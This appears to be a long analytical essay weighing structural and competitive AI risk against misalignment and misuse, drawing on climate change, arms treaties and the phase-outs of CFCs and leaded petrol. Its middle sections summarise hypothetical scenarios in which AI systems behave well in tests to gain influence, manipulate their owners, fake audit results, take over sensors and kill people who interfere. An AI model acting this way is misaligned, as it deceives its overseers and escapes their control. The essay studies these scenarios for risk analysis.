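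Steinhardt also looks at other species, which provide the only large set of extinction cases. About a third of mammal species disappeared between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, and he thinks human hunting was probably the main cause outside islands. Most predators starve when their prey becomes scarce, so they don't wipe it out, but humans could because they had other food. Steinhardt concludes that species mostly die out through natural disasters, habitat damage, or the arrival of another species that they aren't adapted to and that doesn't depend on them for its survival.

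Both sides of the debate can cite past extinctions. A new species that doesn't need the old one resembles misaligned AI, but it also resembles the automated companies in Critch's story. In a count of endangered species that Steinhardt adapted, habitat destruction threatened about 360, invasive species 250, and hunting and fishing 130. Habitat destruction is a structural harm from the human side, since farmers and loggers who clear a forest are usually trying to earn a living. From the animals' side, a more capable species with different aims is taking what they need, whether or not the loggers are competing with each other.

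Misaligned AI caused none of the deaths in these lists because it didn't exist yet. The lists would be the same whether misaligned AI was harmless or about to kill everyone, so they can't show how its danger compares with that of structural causes. They do show that rivalry and bad incentives can help kill tens of millions of people, which few people on either side would deny.

### Climate change as harm without a villain

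Krueger also compares AI with climate change. Zwetsloot and Dafoe list climate change with segregation and war as bad outcomes that can arise even if no one wants them.

Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $200 of damage, spread over the whole world, and one country bears 1% of it. That country loses only $2 from each tonne it emits, so it has an incentive to reject any cut that costs more than $2 a tonne, although the world would gain from any cut costing less than $200. Much of the damage also falls on people who aren't born yet and have no vote. Carlsmith argued that AI developers have a similar incentive. *Governing the unprecedented* adds that both fields face scientific uncertainty, political inertia and the temptation to let others make the sacrifices.

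Some actors do deserve particular blame for climate change, though. In Eos' *UN Emissions Gap Report*, Rachel Cleetus of the Union of Concerned Scientists blames inadequate action by richer countries and "continued climate deception and obstruction by fossil fuel interests". Companies that mislead the public know more and choose more freely than commuters do. Still, nobody set out to heat the planet, and no single company or country could have stopped the warming, so climate change meets the strict rule more easily than most of the disasters in the table.

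Frontier AI has far fewer actors, since a few companies, nearly all in two countries, build the most capable models. FJehn (2026), in *Who shapes global risk?*, observes that people differ enormously in their influence over global dangers, and that his neighbours can do nothing about a nuclear war between India and Pakistan. Having few actors should make agreement easier. In the example above, a country that bore a quarter of the damage would accept cuts costing up to $50 a tonne. It also weakens the claim that nobody is responsible, because one leading developer's decision can noticeably change the risk, unlike one driver's.

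But each actor also has more to gain from holding out. *Why AGI is not like climate change* uses payoffs much like those that supporters of racing seem to assume. Each player does better by racing whatever the other does, but when both race, the result is the worst one for humanity. Countries deciding on emissions can rank their options the same way, so those payoffs alone don't distinguish AI from climate change. The size of the prize is a more convincing difference, because no country expects to dominate the world by emitting more than its neighbours. The policy institute Chatham House considers proactive, coordinated governance of AI unlikely, partly because the United States has no incentive to hold back its own industry. It thinks a lasting system may emerge only after a crisis.

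Progress on climate change is also easier to measure than progress on AI risk. Scientists can track temperatures and the carbon dioxide in the air, and any country can check the results. The Inquirer opinion column *AI's greatest risk* argues that AI has no such agreed indicators and that countries now compete even over how to define the risk. A climate treaty can set a limit in degrees or tonnes, but no comparable unit exists for people's loss of influence over institutions, and labour's share of income is a poor substitute.

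AI may also leave much less time to respond. *Governing the unprecedented* contrasts a danger that unfolds over generations with AI, which could compress decades of risk into a few rounds of training. This difference matters more for a race to release a dangerous system than for gradual disempowerment.

Some climate damage is permanent too. Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares* describes low-lying islands that are already becoming uninhabitable, and cooling the planet later won't restore lost species. But climate damage increases with warming, so late action still prevents some of it. People who failed to prevent 1.5°C of warming can still try to prevent 2°C, whereas no one could try again after human extinction.

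### What climate policy has achieved

Expected warming has fallen considerably since the 2015 Paris Agreement. At the time, Climate Action Tracker, a group that assesses governments' climate measures, projected 3.6°C by 2100 under existing policies, according to Skeptical Science's *On the death of RCP8.5*. The group's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7°C, or 1.9°C if governments keep all their promises. The United Nations Environment Programme projects 2.8°C under current policies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026).

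Skeptical Science estimates that policy and technology together have cut expected warming by about 0.7°C, measured against an average of projections without new climate policy. It is much harder to isolate the effect of policy, and of the Paris Agreement in particular, since clean energy would have become cheaper without the agreement. Researchers have also lowered their worst case for 2100 from 4.5°C to 3.5°C, according to Euronews (2026). That change exaggerates the progress because, as the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather points out, the highest scenarios were never meant to show the most likely result of doing nothing.

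Progress on climate change has recently stalled. Climate Action Tracker finds that good and bad policies have roughly cancelled out for five years, and its warming projection has risen slightly from 2.6°C, mostly because of better data. Emissions have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016, down from 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). A temporary breach of the 1.5°C limit is now unavoidable.

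This record counts against the strongest form of the structural argument, in which competition overrides every attempt to restrain it. Thousands of governments and companies have reduced a danger that none of them could remove alone, though cheap substitutes helped them a great deal. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, which defends the analogy, mentions that solar power now costs less than coal. A power company can therefore cut emissions and save money. An AI developer that waits a year for better safety research gets no similar financial benefit unless customers or insurers start paying for safety.

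### Climate change as an extinction risk

Most experts on existential risk don't expect climate change to kill everyone. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 10 for AI that doesn't share human values. He also thought warming could make other dangers worse, for example by adding to tension between great powers. Steinhardt worries more about knock-on effects such as political unrest than about the heat.

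Some researchers think this is too confident. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp et al., 2022) argued that scientists had dangerously neglected the possibility of worldwide collapse or extinction. Even the amount of warming is quite uncertain. Skeptical Science's *Moving away from high-end emissions scenarios* gives a range of 1.9°C to 3.7°C under current policies, and Hausfather says it's difficult to rule out 4°C or more. But the lack of research on the worst outcomes is a reason to study them, and is little evidence of how likely they are.

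Far more people accept that climate change does wide harm short of extinction. Climate Action Tracker's report mentions more than 50,000 deaths in Europe in the summer of 2026 alone. So the analogy is good support for expecting AI competition to hurt a great many people, but poor support for expecting it to end humanity. Taken literally, it suggests that structural risk is a small part of the existential risk from AI. If structural risk were as likely to cause an existential catastrophe as Ord thinks climate change is, it would add 0.1 percentage points to his 10% for AI with the wrong values, or about 1% of the total.

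Critch could reasonably answer that climate change limits itself in a way that an automated economy would not. People burn the fuel, so a disaster that killed most of them would also cut most of the emissions. The fossil fuel economy is like Steinhardt's ordinary predator, which can't outlast its prey. A machine economy that no longer needed people could keep growing after they were gone. That would make AI competition much more dangerous than climate change, but climate change offers no example of such an economy, so the argument has to rest on how an automated economy would work.

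## The objection that the harm comes from misalignment or misuse

Critics of the structural view argue that an automated economy that no longer needs people can threaten them in only two ways. A company's AI could harm the company's owners, which would be misalignment, or it could harm other people on the owners' orders, which would mean the owners were misusing it or concentrating power in their own hands. Competition may make either outcome more likely, but on this view it isn't a separate source of catastrophe.

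### Why an obedient company would harm its owners

Christiano put this objection to Critch in their discussion of the Production Web. In Critch's scenario, automated companies roughly maximise production, and Christiano asked why any company would do that if its AI systems were aligned with its shareholders. An aligned company would also automate everything, trade at full speed and reinvest nearly all its income, so from outside it would look like its rivals. But its shareholders could still ask for the proceeds and get them. Christiano wanted Critch to point to the decision where such a company turns its resources against its shareholders.

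Christiano found the ending of Critch's story just as puzzling. Humans run out of food and oxygen while the machines keep getting new factories and electricity. Christiano argued that if AI systems can secure those, systems that wanted to help humans should be able to secure farmland and air. Long before that point, an aligned chief executive would tell the board where things were heading. He also thought Critch's reasoning would apply equally to humans trading with each other, yet he believes that most of what people produce today still ends up as things people want.

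Carl Shulman made a similar argument about governments. By his 2021 figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China accounted for over $54 trillion of a world economy of more than $130 trillion, and for an even larger share of AI and computing. These governments already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers don't lie to them, their leaders will learn that unregulated competition is about to kill everyone, including them. There are few enough of these governments to strike a deal, and they could give up a lot of growth and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. Shulman concluded that making each AI system reasonably honest and helpful to its own user would eliminate "a supermajority of the risk".

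Shulman conceded that the United States and China might still wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, but thought they probably wouldn't. He also called competition the main reason anyone would give a badly aligned system enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. He therefore accepted that competition contributes to the danger, but doubted that much danger would remain without misalignment.

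Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, argued that aligned systems could solve the cooperation problem for us. If researchers achieve *single-single alignment*, where one AI system does what its one user wants, the user can ask the system to design a successor that is better at cooperating. Kosoy added that an uncooperative system has a reason to change even if it sees only a small chance that others will do the same. For example, if a system loses 1 unit by switching and gains 200 when the other system also switches, a chance above 0.5% is enough. She thought it plausible that this reduces the cooperation problem to single-single alignment, but wanted more research. Her argument works best if a system can easily tell which others have really switched. Otherwise a cooperative system might be easy to exploit, which would increase the loss from switching.

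Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the convincing versions of the gradual disempowerment story either rely on misalignment or end with a few humans holding the power. He therefore treats it as a useful way of looking at those two dangers rather than as an important danger of its own. He also doesn't think that handing decisions to AI is bad in itself. Humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and he thinks an aligned system that made better decisions could increase people's effective control over their situation.

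### The same events as a failure of alignment

Christiano has written two stories that resemble Critch's but give a different diagnosis. The earlier one, *What failure looks like* (2019), starts from the fact that trial and error works best on goals people can measure. A campaigner can test which messages get Bob to vote for Alice, but those tests won't show whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. As AI makes trial and error far more powerful, institutions get better at raising profits or lowering reported crime, and these measures stop reflecting what people cared about. Investors "own" ever more profitable companies, but their advisers manipulate them into believing that their money is having an effect.

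The second half of that story is more violent. Training may produce systems that seek influence, and such systems would behave well in tests to gain it. They stay useful until a war, cyberattack or natural disaster leaves humans unable to recover from widespread failures. Then many of them stop cooperating at about the same time. Christiano calls the problems in both halves the most important ones if researchers fail to solve *intent alignment*, which means getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want.

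In 2021, shortly after Critch published the Production Web, Christiano posted a second story. In it, AI runs factories, investments and armies that humans no longer understand, so people judge the systems by results. Early failures are embarrassing but fixable. For example, an AI financial adviser puts its client into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. Developers respond with more cameras, more audits and penalties for problems discovered later. This works until the systems can control every sensor. They then make the sensors show good results forever, and stop or kill anyone who interferes.

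| | Critch's Production Web | Christiano, 2019 | Christiano, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the systems pursue | Production | Easily measured goals, and sometimes influence | Results that look good to humans afterwards |
| Why people don't stop them | Companies that slow down lose business | States that slow down fall behind economically and militarily | A country that stops alone becomes militarily irrelevant |
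| How it ends | Machines use up what humans need | Humans lose influence gradually, or in a cascade of failures | Humans are dead or powerless while the sensors show good news |
| Author's diagnosis | Failure to bargain | Failure of intent alignment | Failure of intent alignment |

Christiano insists that every machine in his 2021 story is misaligned. The AI financial adviser, for example, invests in a Ponzi scheme even though it can predict that its client will be furious. An aligned AI watchdog would have honestly explained the coming danger. But he also lists other ways people could have avoided the disaster, including a deal made in advance, more far-sighted decision-makers and a competent world government.

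Rohin Shah, who reviewed both 2021 stories for a newsletter on alignment research, thought each depended on both an alignment failure and a coordination failure. He wrote that neither story would be very plausible if either failure were removed or greatly reduced. Critch agreed. Under the counting rule used earlier, such a catastrophe would count towards the attributable share of each cause.

Critch agrees that the Production Web story needs at least some misalignment, which makes it a weak example of structure as a distinct source of catastrophe. His later account, in which successionists willingly let machines replace humanity, doesn't need misalignment because the machines may be perfectly obedient. But critics can classify much of that account as misuse.

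### Alignment as a matter of degree

Critch's main reply was that Christiano treats alignment as something a system either has or lacks, while Critch treats it as a matter of degree. A company deploys a system once it is reliable enough to give the company an advantage, which may be well short of what humanity would need if every company deployed one. In Critch's scenario, boards then give up a little more alignment each time they cancel a meeting with their automated chief executive.

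To Christiano, a system that keeps its owner happy from day to day while drifting further from what the owner really wants is a standard example of misalignment. In his view, a system that takes someone's property and won't return it on request is misaligned, even if daily supervision would have prevented the theft. He also saw a tension between Critch's expectation that companies will solve single-single alignment, because they have strong reasons to, and Critch's story, in which the shareholders end up with nothing.

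Critch warned against rounding "almost aligned" up to "aligned" by comparing two numbers. Raising 1 to the power of one million gives 1, but raising 0.9999 to the same power gives about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is practically zero. The force of the comparison depends on what the 0.9999 would measure, which he didn't say.

If each of a million AI systems had a 99.99% chance of never failing badly, and their failures were independent, we would expect about 100 failures and almost certainly at least one. If instead every failure came from one flaw that all the systems shared, there would be a 99.99% chance of no failures and a 0.01% chance of a million at once. The average number of failures is 100 in both cases. When systems share a flaw like this, assuming independence greatly exaggerates the chance that something goes wrong. It also hides the possibility that every system fails at once, which is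 more dangerous because a large economy can survive 100 scattered failures.

Real systems probably fall between these extremes. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines whether different alignment techniques fail independently or share weaknesses. A second safeguard adds little if it fails under the same conditions as the first. A million systems trained by a few developers with similar methods are likely to share more flaws than a million unrelated ones.

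The 0.9999 could also be the fraction of alignment that survives each decision. This fits Critch's story better, since his companies drift a little at a time. Half of the original alignment would be gone after about 6,900 decisions. But this assumes that every error pushes in the same direction and that nobody corrects them. If the board reviews the system after every 1,000 decisions and repairs half of the accumulated drift, alignment settles into a range between about 83% and 91%. The number supports Critch only if boards stop making such repairs, which is what he expects competition to cause.

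A participant in the discussion suggested that Christiano and Critch were imagining very different meetings. If a small team can correct the system in a couple of days, the system was only slightly misaligned at the start, and competition causes much of the harm by making even two days seem too slow. If correcting it takes a large share of the effort that went into training it, the system was badly misaligned from the start. The participant guessed that Christiano expects meetings to get harder as systems become more capable, while Critch expects them to stay fairly easy but to seem too slow under competition.

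Slightly misaligned systems might also correct themselves. Davidson doubts that partial alignment would last, because companies could set millions of AI systems to work on the problem, each thinking over 100 times faster than a human. Systems aligned well enough to make progress would produce better-aligned successors, which would then do the same. Systems too misaligned to help might sabotage the work, as in the usual story of AI takeover. Critch had considered whether nearly aligned systems would converge on full alignment, but he doubted that many would be close enough. He also doubted that closeness could be defined without knowing how other people and companies would behave.

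Davidson allows that systems could stay in the middle if alignment gets harder as they become smarter, or if it always reduces their performance. Krueger expects a large reduction. In that case, he told Davidson, the world could have misaligned AI despite having a solution to alignment, because competition would keep people from using it. A resulting disaster would be an alignment failure, but more research on how to align AI wouldn't have prevented it.

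### Whom the systems obey

Kulveit thinks Davidson's thesis is true only on a very demanding definition of alignment. If an aligned system must do what all of humanity would want on reflection, then any disaster implies misalignment. He prefers a more ordinary definition, on which an aligned system does what its developer wants and approves of, and resolves conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad. He thinks people could still lose control to such systems.

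Davidson accepted this definition for the sake of argument and still disagreed, so the dispute is about more than the definition. He said that if AI were that well behaved, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI systems that seek power.

Kulveit expects developers to align AI with institutions and not with the people nominally in charge of them. He doubts that current systems are aligned to individuals at all, and he doesn't think anyone is seriously trying to align them that way. Suppose a citizen asks an AI adviser whether people are losing control of their government. The adviser says yes, and that only a massive reform would help. But it can't explain how to achieve that reform, because other AI systems loyal to the government are monitoring it and would treat such advice as an attempt to destabilise the state. It offers mental health tips instead. The adviser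 is honest and obeys the institutions that control it, but it is of little use to the citizen.

Davidson tried to construct the strongest case for human disempowerment with alignment solved, and found a reason people might not be warned. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies sell it. A company doesn't like to admit that its product is misleading, so even its owners and staff may end up relying on it. Governments likewise want systems that justify their policies. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely, because AI has to be truthful wherever customers can check its answers, and that truthfulness might carry over to other subjects. Employees would also have strong reasons to want an honest version for their own use.

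### AI representatives

Ryan Greenblatt thinks most of these problems would be manageable if people had AI representatives, meaning systems aligned to them personally that advise and act for them. Shareholders, board members and officials could ask what would happen under different ways of running their organisations. If an arrangement would leave them powerless, they would choose another. He expects ordinary self-interest to be enough for some humans to keep most of the power, without generosity or even much cooperation. He accepts that people could use AI to seize power from each other, but he can't picture very powerful people failing to ask for advice before the organisations they run deceive them.

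A defender of the disempowerment argument replied with a thought experiment. Two teams, each made up of humans and AI systems, compete, and whichever is more powerful at the end of the week survives. One team tells its AI to maximise the team's power. The other gives its AI the same goal but requires that its humans stay in charge. The defender expects the first team to survive but its humans to lose control.

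Greenblatt objected that the condition needn't be much of a handicap. If alignment is solved, the second team's AI can pursue power just as effectively while using few resources to keep its humans alive, and let them decide later how to use what it has gained. It would then win about half the time. He also considered the case where alignment isn't solved and the careful team spends a month working on it. If the team's head start is equally likely to be anything from minus three to plus three months, it begins more than a month ahead, and so still finishes first, a third of the time. If the month's work has a 50% chance of success, the team wins with an aligned system 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 of the time, a third as often as when alignment is already solved.

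In Greenblatt's example, the delay happens once. If each new generation of AI needed another month of safety work, three generations would use up even the largest head start, and the careful team would never win. Greenblatt thought this might be the real disagreement, because his opponent seemed to expect safety to remain a burden forever. He added that losing the race this way would be a familiar failure to align AI and wouldn't look much like gradual disempowerment.

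They also disagreed about whether people would have time to use the advice. Greenblatt's opponent thought that if AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, a company that waits hours or weeks for its humans to think will fail. Greenblatt answered that people could let an aligned representative decide for them and still control who spends the profits. He put the cost of feeding all of humanity at about 1% of the world's current output. Someone else objected that food is a low standard and that living as comfortably as today would take closer to 100%. If output grew a hundredfold, today's level of comfort would take about 1% of the new total, so the objection is strongest before output has grown much.

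Kulveit's *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* [sic] (2025) argues that states and companies will have AI representatives too.

Large companies can buy more computing power than most citizens, so a person suing one might bring a cheap model to face the best one available. Companies can already afford better lawyers, but those lawyers are limited to human thinking, and a clever opponent can sometimes outwit them. Kulveit expects AI to remove that limit. A company's AI systems can also share information and strategy easily, while millions of personal AI representatives serve people who want different things. He still thinks these representatives would help somewhat, but he thinks people also need a state committed to keeping its citizens powerful.

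One reader of Kulveit's essay proposed that the government give every citizen an equally powerful AI representative and have these representatives debate under fixed rules. This would deal with unequal computing power inside the debate, but the government would also have to ban or restrain stronger systems outside it. Another reader repeated Christiano's question of why companies would end up doing things that are catastrophic for their own shareholders.

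Duvenaud accepts Greenblatt's account of their disagreement. He and his co-authors claim that even fully aligned personal representatives won't necessarily solve important collective action problems, though he isn't certain. He illustrates the worry with monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a city. Some humans faithfully represent the monkeys, but others care only about their own growth. The representatives can't take part in the city's economy as freely as their competitors, so they slowly lose influence. Companies and governments keep bidding for the land, and even monkeys with investments eventually have to sell it, then go broke paying rent.

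The monkeys' position depends on their investments growing more slowly than their rent. Greenblatt and Davidson deny that this would happen to people with good AI advisers. In his interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud admitted that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why humans wouldn't keep collecting some small rent forever, but he thinks they would be very vulnerable. In the version published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he suggests that people might come to see supporting "legacy" humans as irresponsible, when the same resources could run perhaps millions of more sympathetic virtual beings. An obedient representative wouldn't necessarily resist that change in people's values.

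### An arms treaty with smarter diplomats

Duvenaud says his view depends on one factual question, whether collective action problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. He imagines several small states in an arms race, each with its own highly capable AI diplomat. They might negotiate a treaty, but they might also race to make binding threats, or reject a complicated power-sharing deal for fear that it would eventually leave them powerless.

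A treaty between two states shows how either answer could be right. Suppose each state gets 10 if both disarm and 4 if both keep arming. A state that cheats gets 14 if nobody notices, but if inspectors catch it, the treaty collapses and both states get 4. With a 30% chance of detection, cheating averages 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 14 = 11, which is more than the 10 from disarming, so neither state can trust the other to disarm. If AI raises the chance of detection to 60%, cheating averages only 8 and the treaty holds. But if AI helps cheaters more than inspectors and the chance of detection falls to 20%, cheating averages 12. Making everyone smarter helps only if it raises the chance of detection above 40%.

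Detection may be especially hard when the weapons are themselves AI systems. Davidson describes a circular problem that could prevent it. One country's AI can't confirm that another's will keep a promise without inspecting its code and training data. The second country refuses the inspection because the inspecting AI might pass its secrets to the first, and nobody has verified that AI either. The two countries could jointly build an inspector that reports only whether a system passed, but each would need to be sure the other hadn't tampered with it.

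Even with reliable inspection, the states would still have to divide the gains from disarming. Krueger argues that no division is obviously correct, so even well-informed leaders can fail to agree. In the example, disarming is worth 12 more in total than an arms race. Suppose the diplomats split this equally unless one of them publicly binds itself to accept no less than 9, in which case the other does best to take 3. If both bind themselves at once, there is no deal and neither gains anything. A diplomat does better by binding itself if it thinks the other is less than 50% likely to do the same. If they have no way to settle which should give way, the equilibrium is for each to bind itself half the time, and the talks fail in a quarter of cases even though both diplomats are perfectly loyal and understand the game completely.

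Now suppose that failure leads to a war in which each state loses 100. Binding is then worthwhile only if the other side has less than about a 3% chance of binding, and in equilibrium the talks fail less than once in a thousand attempts. This favours Shulman, who expects leaders to treat their own imminent deaths more like a nuclear war than like climate change. The result also depends on leaders knowing how bad failure would be, which good AI advisers could help with. But if AI diplomats can make threats faster than anyone can see or withdraw them, the talks are more likely to fail than this calculation suggests.

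Another participant in the Critch discussion proposed a flash war in which the AI systems are loyal but less competent than their owners believe. The systems recommend automatic threats, and leaders agree because the same systems have done well at other tasks. Shulman found it implausible that leaders would irrevocably hand nuclear decisions to systems so bad at forecasting. The participant replied that governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. The two disagree about how well leaders judge their advisers, and aligning the advisers more closely with the leaders wouldn't settle that.

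### Which disagreements are about words

Whether to call Critch's automated chief executive "misaligned" is mostly a question of wording, since Critch and Christiano were judging the same behaviour. When Christiano said the story seemed to describe misaligned companies, Critch replied that he would have called them "imperfectly aligned" but was happy to use Christiano's word. They still disagreed about what would happen.

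The boundary with misuse is similarly unclear. The researcher Katja Grace imagines a businessman, Bob, whose AI strategists eventually put all the resources in the universe into thriving 21st-century businesses. Bob knowingly chose this over a long human future, which sounds like misuse. But the outcome satisfied the AI systems' strange values, which sounds like misalignment, and lawmakers may have left the decision to Bob by accident. The choice of label affects how many catastrophes are counted under each cause, but not how likely this outcome is.

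The factual disagreements are about how much speed or performance must be given up for control and safety, and how powerful people will behave. Christiano expects a company to be able to act at full speed and still answer to its owners, while Critch expects owners to have to choose between speed and control. Greenblatt expects safety to require a limited delay, while Krueger expects it to keep reducing performance. Davidson and Shulman expect powerful people to get honest warnings and act on them, which Kulveit doubts.

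Highly automated companies could provide evidence on the first of these. Critch should become less worried if such companies keep paying their shareholders and changing course on request, and don't fall behind rivals with weaker oversight. Christiano should become more worried if companies whose systems reliably follow instructions keep cutting back oversight to stay in business, and their owners then can't restore it. A case where owners lost control of a system that had been deceiving them wouldn't help decide between the two views, because both men already expect that to be dangerous.

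The strongest evidence against Davidson and Shulman's view would be a group of leaders who receive accurate warnings from AI advisers they trust, all want to avoid the outcome, and still fail to prevent it. One critic of AI representatives thinks climate change already shows this, since governments have detailed scientific warnings and do too little. Shulman answers that climate change doesn't threaten the leaders themselves with imminent death. A better test would be a danger that leaders expected to kill them.

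Duvenaud's question is the easiest to test on a small scale. Researchers could give successive generations of AI models the same treaty to negotiate, with equally capable models on every side, and count how often the talks fail. They could then test Kulveit's worry about unequal representatives by making one side stronger. Kulveit's research group began experiments on how AI systems bargain and compromise, but cut them back to almost nothing for lack of funding. If the talks failed less often with each generation, even when cheating and binding threats were possible, Duvenaud would have reason to move towards Greenblatt's view. More frequent failures would give Greenblatt less reason to expect that giving everyone a better adviser would be enough.

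## Whether slow harms leave time for correction

Many structural stories unfold gradually, which suggests that people will notice the problem and fix it. Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that an AI takeover or a coup may become obvious only when it is too late to respond, and that powerful AI systems or people would fight anyone who tried. By contrast, a slow loss of influence gives people time to understand it, and they could use advanced AI to help. Their reasons to act also get stronger as the harm gets worse, and nobody would want the process to continue if all humans were about to lose all their power.

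Davidson also asks, reasonably, why people could never rein AI back in if the AI systems weren't seeking power. Other people might resist the attempt. Companies that profit from a harmful product usually defend it, and so do people who have come to depend on it.

### What correction requires

To correct a slow harm, people have to detect it, agree on its cause, have the power to stop it, and be able to reverse it without unacceptable losses. AI could make each of these harder.

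Slow harms are hard to detect when no single event is clearly harmful. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, imagine someone who keeps asking an AI assistant whether a quarrel proves that others can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule. But over many sessions, the assistant may learn which explanations the user accepts and make other views harder to consider. Tests that grade one answer at a time would miss this. The example is hypothetical, and Li and colleagues use research on social media only to suggest what to look for in chatbots.

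Even when a change is visible, its cause may be disputed. If a user becomes lonelier, the assistant may be responsible, or loneliness may have led the user to the assistant. Averages can also hide differences between people. Li and colleagues cite a study of adolescents in which social media use was associated with better moods for some, worse moods for others, and little difference for the rest. Changes across a whole economy are also hard to attribute to AI. Labour's share of American income, for example, was falling long before modern AI.

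People also need enough power to act on evidence of harm. As AI takes over their work, they may have lost their bargaining power by the time that evidence is strongest.

Powerful people would keep their influence longer, but they might not use it. To make the best case against his own view, Davidson imagined a world where AI systems waste most resources on things no human values. Its leaders aren't going to die, so they have little selfish reason to intervene. There are hundreds of them, and some refuse deals that would benefit everyone because they think the other side is evil. Many people take warnings as attacks on their status and ignore even rigorous studies.

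Davidson thinks a cultural change that large is unlikely. Cultures often change because an older generation dies, and he expects people to live much longer. Someone replied that old people usually lose influence well before they die, once they stop working and lose touch, and that *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts the same for almost everyone.

Finally, dependence on AI can become too hard to reverse. A country that stopped training radiologists for 20 years would need about a decade to train new ones, and it would have few experienced radiologists left to teach them. In the meantime, its hospitals would have to keep using AI they no longer trusted. A company that rehired people might lose business to rivals that didn't.

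A slow harm may also leave only a few years for correction. Suppose the share of government decisions that no official can check starts at 1% and doubles every year. If the public notices the problem at 10% and nobody can reverse it after 50%, people have about 2.3 years to act. Noticing at 5% would give them just one more year. If the share doubled every five years instead, they would have almost 12 years after noticing at 10%. In this example, slowing the process helps much more than noticing it a little sooner.

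### Ozone and leaded petrol

Two pollution problems show how much the speed of correction can vary. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Lead in petrol made engines run more smoothly but poisoned the air.

| | Ozone depletion | Leaded petrol |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 1974: chemists propose that CFCs destroy ozone | 1924: five workers die at a US refinery making the lead additive |
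| Strong evidence of wide harm | 1985: British scientists report a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica | 1965: a geochemist estimates that Americans carry about 100 times the natural amount of lead |
| Main legal response | 1987: countries adopt the Montreal Protocol | 1973: the US orders a gradual reduction |
| End of most use | 1996 in rich countries, 2010 in developing ones | 1996 in US road vehicles, 2021 worldwide |
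| Outcome | Slow recovery of the ozone layer | Much less lead in people's blood, but lasting harm to many exposed as children |

Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol 13 years after the first warning and two years after the discovery of the ozone hole. A few companies made most CFCs and could expect to sell the substitutes. The largest, DuPont, dropped its opposition to international limits in 1986. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Governments first planned to halve CFC production and later agreed to phase it out completely.

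Detection nearly failed, however. A NASA satellite had recorded the same low ozone levels that the British scientists found, but its software had flagged them as possible errors.

Leaded petrol took far longer to phase out. After the 1924 refinery deaths, a US government panel found no good grounds for a ban and recommended more research. For about four decades, much of that research came from Robert Kehoe, a scientist paid by the industry, who argued that the amounts most people absorbed were harmless. The geochemist Clair Patterson challenged this in 1965. The phase-out became easier when American carmakers adopted catalytic converters in the 1970s, because lead ruins the converters. Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, 97 years after the deaths.

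The ozone layer will recover slowly despite the quick response to CFCs, because the chemicals last for decades in the atmosphere. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives an expected recovery date of about 2066 for Antarctica, 79 years after the treaty. Scientists moved a related recovery date from 2049 to 2066 for reasons that include changed modelling assumptions and leaks from old equipment, according to the University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery*.

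The treaty also exempts chemicals that manufacturers use as ingredients for other products. Reimann (2026) reports that about 3.6% of these chemicals escape, while earlier projections assumed 0.5%. If leaks continue at the higher rate, they could delay recovery by about seven years, to 2073 in the scenario MIT describes.

Short-term measurements can mislead people about slow trends. The 2025 ozone hole was one of the smallest in decades, according to WMO (2026), but ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that the next year's was the largest in ten years. NOAA (2026), the US ocean and weather agency, attributes the 2026 loss to the weather and says long-term recovery is still on track. Scientists can distinguish the weather's effect from the long-term trend only because they have decades of measurements. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring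 network shrinks* (2026) reports WMO's warning that the ability to track the recovery is disappearing.

AI has few leading producers, as CFCs did, but as with leaded petrol, those producers hold much of the evidence, such as records of how people use their chatbots. Governments may also come to rely on AI for advice about how to regulate it, a problem that neither chemical posed.

### Many small disruptions and one shock

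A society might fix each problem as it appears and still grow more fragile. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh develops this idea as the *accumulative hypothesis* in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions interact for years and weaken society until some shock causes an irreversible collapse. She contrasts this with *decisive* catastrophes, such as a superintelligent system abruptly taking over.

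Her main scenario takes place in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake media has made rational public debate almost impossible, governments watch their citizens closely, and badly secured household devices give hackers a way to attack essential services. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. People no longer trust official information, which makes it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

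As a society weakens, smaller and more common shocks can destroy it. Suppose a shock large enough to destroy a healthy society comes once every 1,000 years on average, and shocks half as large come twice as often, similar to the pattern Steinhardt found for wars and famines. If the society can withstand only half as much as before, it will meet a fatal shock about once every 500 years. If it can withstand only a tenth as much, it will meet one about once every 100 years. People might see only ordinary accidents and recoveries while the danger grew tenfold. If a cyberattack then destroyed the society, they might blame the hackers and overlook the decades of damage that made the attack so destructive.

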